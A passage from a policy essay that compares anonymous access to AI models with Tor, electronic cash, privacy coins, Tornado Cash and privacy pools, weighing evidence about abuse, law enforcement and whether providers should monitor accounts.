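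An anonymous service's account with an AI provider is in the same position as a Tor exit relay's address. The provider may block the account despite the revenue from honest customers, just as some websites blocked Tor even though honest shoppers used it.

The dispute led to some technical progress. Prince suggested that Tor Browser could solve one puzzle and then give each website a blind-signed token as proof, and this idea developed into Privacy Pass. In 2018 Cloudflare also began serving its customers' websites through hidden services of its own. Eligible visitors no longer had to solve CAPTCHAs, and Cloudflare could slow down one abusive connection without slowing everyone on the same exit relay. Open Anonymity uses a separate key for each session, which similarly lets an AI provider limit one abusive session without limiting the others.

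### Wikipedia edits through Tor

Wikipedia has tried to stop people from editing through Tor since at least 2005. Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, found thousands of edits that got through and compared them with edits by other newcomers.

Other editors were more likely to undo edits made through Tor, but those edits were otherwise similar in quality to edits by people without accounts and to the first edits of newly registered users. A companion study, *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019), found that many of the Tor users followed Wikipedia's norms.

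This is the best evidence that people who seek anonymity behave much like everyone else. But it covers only those who got past Wikipedia's block on Tor, who may have been unusually persistent or lucky. Wikipedia might also have received many more bad edits if it had openly welcomed Tor users.

In *Privacy, Anonymity, and Perceived Risk in Open Collaboration*, McDonald, Hill and colleagues (2019) interviewed staff at five organisations that host projects built by volunteers. Four of the five allowed contributions through Tor. They can be lenient because a volunteer can undo a bad contribution. An AI provider that answers a dangerous question cannot take the answer back, so it has reason to be stricter even if its anonymous users are no worse.

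### Electronic cash

David Chaum founded DigiCash around 1990 to build a digital payment system using blind signatures. A customer withdrew digital coins from a bank and spent them online, and the bank could not tell which customer had spent which coin. The bank could see how much each shop received, because shops had to deposit the coins there to get paid. Chaum intended this to make the system unattractive for bribery and black markets.

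Mark Twain Bank in St. Louis began offering the coins in 1995, but only about 5,000 customers and 300 merchants signed up. Shops saw no reason to accept money that few customers had, so customers had few places to spend it and no reason to get it. Credit cards already worked online, and most people did not mind that their bank could see what they bought. DigiCash filed for bankruptcy in 1998.

DigiCash's failure is a discouraging precedent for advocates who expect people to pay for unlinkable AI, though it is not evidence about crime. An AI relay does have one advantage over DigiCash, because it needs only one provider to accept its traffic, while DigiCash needed thousands of shops to change how they took payment.

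### The perfect crime

In 1992 the cryptographers Sebastiaan von Solms and David Naccache described how a kidnapper could use Chaum's invention to collect a ransom without any risk of capture:

1. The kidnapper makes up a set of coins, blinds them and sends them to the authorities.
2. The kidnapper demands that the bank sign the blinded coins and publish the results in a newspaper.
3. The kidnapper buys the newspaper, removes the blinding and now has valid money.

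Collecting a cash ransom is dangerous because the police can watch the drop-off point and record the notes' serial numbers. A ransom paid in blindly signed digital coins does not have to be collected in person, and the bank cannot recognise the coins when someone spends them because it has never seen them in their final form. Fair blind signatures were a response to this problem.

A similar crime did become common, though with a different technology. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's computers and demand payment in cryptocurrency, and the analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that they received more than $1 billion in 2023. Most of them used Bitcoin, which is pseudonymous: every payment appears on a public list under an account number instead of a name. After the US company Colonial Pipeline paid a gang 75 bitcoins in 2021, the FBI traced the payment and recovered most of the coins within about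 a month.

Von Solms and Naccache were therefore right that digital money would make extortion easier, but the criminals did not need perfect anonymity, because distance, speed and a lack of police cooperation in some countries were enough. Investigators could follow a lasting pseudonym, which supports the case for pseudonyms as a compromise in AI. But the pseudonym did not prevent the crime, and most victims never got their money back.

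### Privacy coins

Newer currencies such as Monero and Zcash can hide the transaction details that Bitcoin makes public. Governments mostly left the currencies alone and put pressure on the exchanges where people trade them for ordinary money. Exchanges have to look for stolen or laundered funds, but they cannot examine a coin's history when it is hidden.

Many exchanges stopped trading these currencies. Bittrex dropped Monero and Zcash in 2021, Binance dropped Monero in 2024, and Kraken dropped it for customers in the European Economic Area later that year. From July 2027, EU law will ban exchanges and similar businesses from handling such currencies.

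Exchanges could not tell honest users of privacy coins such as Monero from criminals, so they turned both away, much as websites did with Tor users. Monero still works, and people can trade it directly with each other, but it is harder to convert into ordinary money.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash adds privacy to Ethereum, whose transactions are otherwise public. It is a set of smart contracts, the self-running programs described earlier. A user deposits a standard amount, such as 10 ether, and later withdraws the same amount to a new account. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the user made one of the deposits, without revealing which one.

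The legal history began three years after the service launched:

- **August 2022:** The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Dutch police arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, two days later.
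- **May 2024:** A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed.
- **November 2024:** A US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law let it block the property of foreign people and organisations, but nobody owned or controlled the contracts.
- **March 2025:** The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list.
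- **August 2025:** A New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

Americans can again use the contracts, which kept running throughout because nobody is able to switch them off.

The $7 billion figure has the same weakness as Cloudflare's 94%. It was close to the total that had passed through the service, and Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, could connect only about $1.5 billion of it to crimes such as theft and fraud. That would still be a large share, about a fifth of the money.

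The court ruling would give little protection to an anonymous AI service. Somebody runs each relay, holds its account with the provider and can shut it down, so a government would have an obvious owner to sanction. The convictions should worry such operators more, because Pertsev and Storm could not control the contracts that held the money, and courts still found them responsible for helping to run a service that criminals used.

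### Privacy pools

In 2023 Buterin and four co-authors proposed a way for honest users of such a service to show that their money did not come from thieves' deposits. In a privacy pool, someone who withdraws money proves that it came from a deposit on a chosen list, without revealing which one.

Suppose ten people each deposit one ether, and investigators find that one deposit came from a theft. Each of the nine honest users can prove that their money came from one of the other nine deposits, without revealing which one. The thief cannot, because the stolen deposit is not among those nine. An exchange can then accept only money that comes with a proof. Honest users have good reason to provide one, so anyone who doesn't looks suspicious.

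A company called 0xbow launched a working version on Ethereum in 2025. The company screens deposits and maintains the list of approved ones. If it rejects a deposit, the owner can still take the money back, but only publicly, to the account it came from.

Someone has to decide which deposits belong on the list, and a government could press that person to exclude its opponents. A thief can also produce a valid proof by withdrawing the money before anyone notices the theft.

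For AI, the equivalent would be a proof that none of a user's earlier sessions is on a list of violations, as in some of the blocking schemes. It would work less well than it does for money, because a provider may never realise that an innocent-looking session was part of something dangerous, whereas investigators can often recognise a stolen deposit from the theft visible on the blockchain. A user's clean record is also weak evidence of what they will ask next, while an exchange mostly wants to know whether a payment came from a clean source.

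### How investigators identified people anyway

Advocates of anonymity often argue that police can catch criminals by other means. Tippe and Tippe (2024) tested this in *Onion Services in the Wild* by studying 136 US court cases involving hidden services, including 63 against drug sellers.

Police rarely had to defeat Tor itself. An attack on the network provided the first identifying lead in only three cases, all of which went back to the same attack. More often, investigators relied on ordinary police work:

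| Method | Used in | First identified the suspect in |
|---|---|---|
| Undercover work | 66.2% of cases | 4.4% |
| Physical surveillance | 58.8% | 19.9% |
| Tracing cryptocurrency | 26.5% | 4.4% |
| Information from accomplices | 21.3% | 10.3% |
| Malware that revealed visitors to a website | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Attacks on Tor | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Drug sellers have to post their parcels, and physical surveillance identified more than a third of the sellers. Others reused a nickname or an email address that led back to their real name. Most of the malware cases came from two large operations against child abuse websites.

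The cases show that criminals can be caught despite anonymity, but not how many escaped. Tippe and Tippe found the cases through US Justice Department press releases, which mostly announce successes.

Some of these methods would also work against people who misuse AI anonymously. Hackers leave traces on their victims' computers, and fraudsters have to collect the money. Undercover work can help, as it did in the case behind the first known warrant for a ChatGPT user's identity.

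Other investigative methods depend on criminals dealing with each other. An undercover agent can join a drug market or pose as a buyer, and an arrested accomplice can name the others. Nobody can join a private conversation between a person and a model. If the model also does work that once required a partner, there is one fewer person who might talk to the police. This favours account-level monitoring, because the provider may be the only other party that could notice misuse.

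If Tor could reveal abusers, it could help police more, but honest users might leave. Ahmad and Liccardi (2020), in *Addressing Anonymous Abuses*, asked 75 Tor users how they would react to different ways of dealing with abuse. Schemes that could reveal a user's identity discouraged legitimate use more than the alternatives did. About half the participants feared that the schemes would be used for other purposes, and about half worried that they could not check how the schemes were applied. Most people who volunteer for a survey about Tor probably care more about anonymity than the average chatbot user does, but an unlinkable service would need to attract such people first.

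### Where AI is different

Tor's relays forward traffic without screening it, and an anonymous payment has no content to screen. An AI provider reads each prompt and can refuse it, so unlinkable inference keeps a safeguard that Tor and Tornado Cash never had. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because the provider's closest equivalent is the website at the other end of a Tor connection. Websites could also read every request, and many still blocked Tor users because they could not identify the harmful requests well enough.

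The provider also produces the help, since a model can write malware that Tor might only carry from one criminal to another. This gives the provider more control over the harm, because there is nothing to deliver if the model refuses, and that again helps the advocates. But it also makes the provider more responsible. A company that writes malware for a stranger has a weaker excuse than a volunteer who forwarded an encrypted message, which supports a duty to look more closely at its customers' activity.

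Tor is also free, so one person can send millions of requests through it. Each session on a paid AI service uses up a token, which makes spam and other bulk abuse expensive. Singh and colleagues also found that most attacks through Tor involved a lot of traffic, so websites might detect them without identifying anyone. Both points favour unlinkable inference where misuse depends on volume, but neither helps against a dangerous project that needs only three sessions.

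AI misuse also differs from Tor abuse in who it harms. A website that lets in Tor users suffers the attacks itself, so it has a strong reason to block them, and often blocks too many. An AI provider earns money from anonymous customers, while the harm from misuse usually falls on someone else. Providers worry about lawsuits and their reputations, but they have less reason than websites to be careful. This is an argument for requiring monitoring by law rather than leaving the decision to each company.

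The most important difference between Tor and AI models is the size of the worst harm. Societies have tolerated Tor for more than 20 years partly because each abuser could do only limited damage. If one anonymous user in ten million got decisive help from a model with a biological weapon, the average user would still look harmless in a study like the one of Wikipedia, but the service could cause a disaster. Tor's record is therefore a very poor guide to the most capable models, for which the possibility of rare and extreme harm favours monitoring. It is a much better guide to models that offer little more help than a search engine and a patient friend could, and for those models it favours anonymity.

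An AI provider can also withdraw anonymous access after offering it, whereas nobody could switch off Tornado Cash after the thefts and nobody can recall the Tor software. A provider could accept anonymous tokens for its weaker models and stop accepting them the same day if the results were bad. This makes unlinkable inference easier to try than Tor or Tornado Cash, although users who came to depend on it would have no guarantee that it would last.
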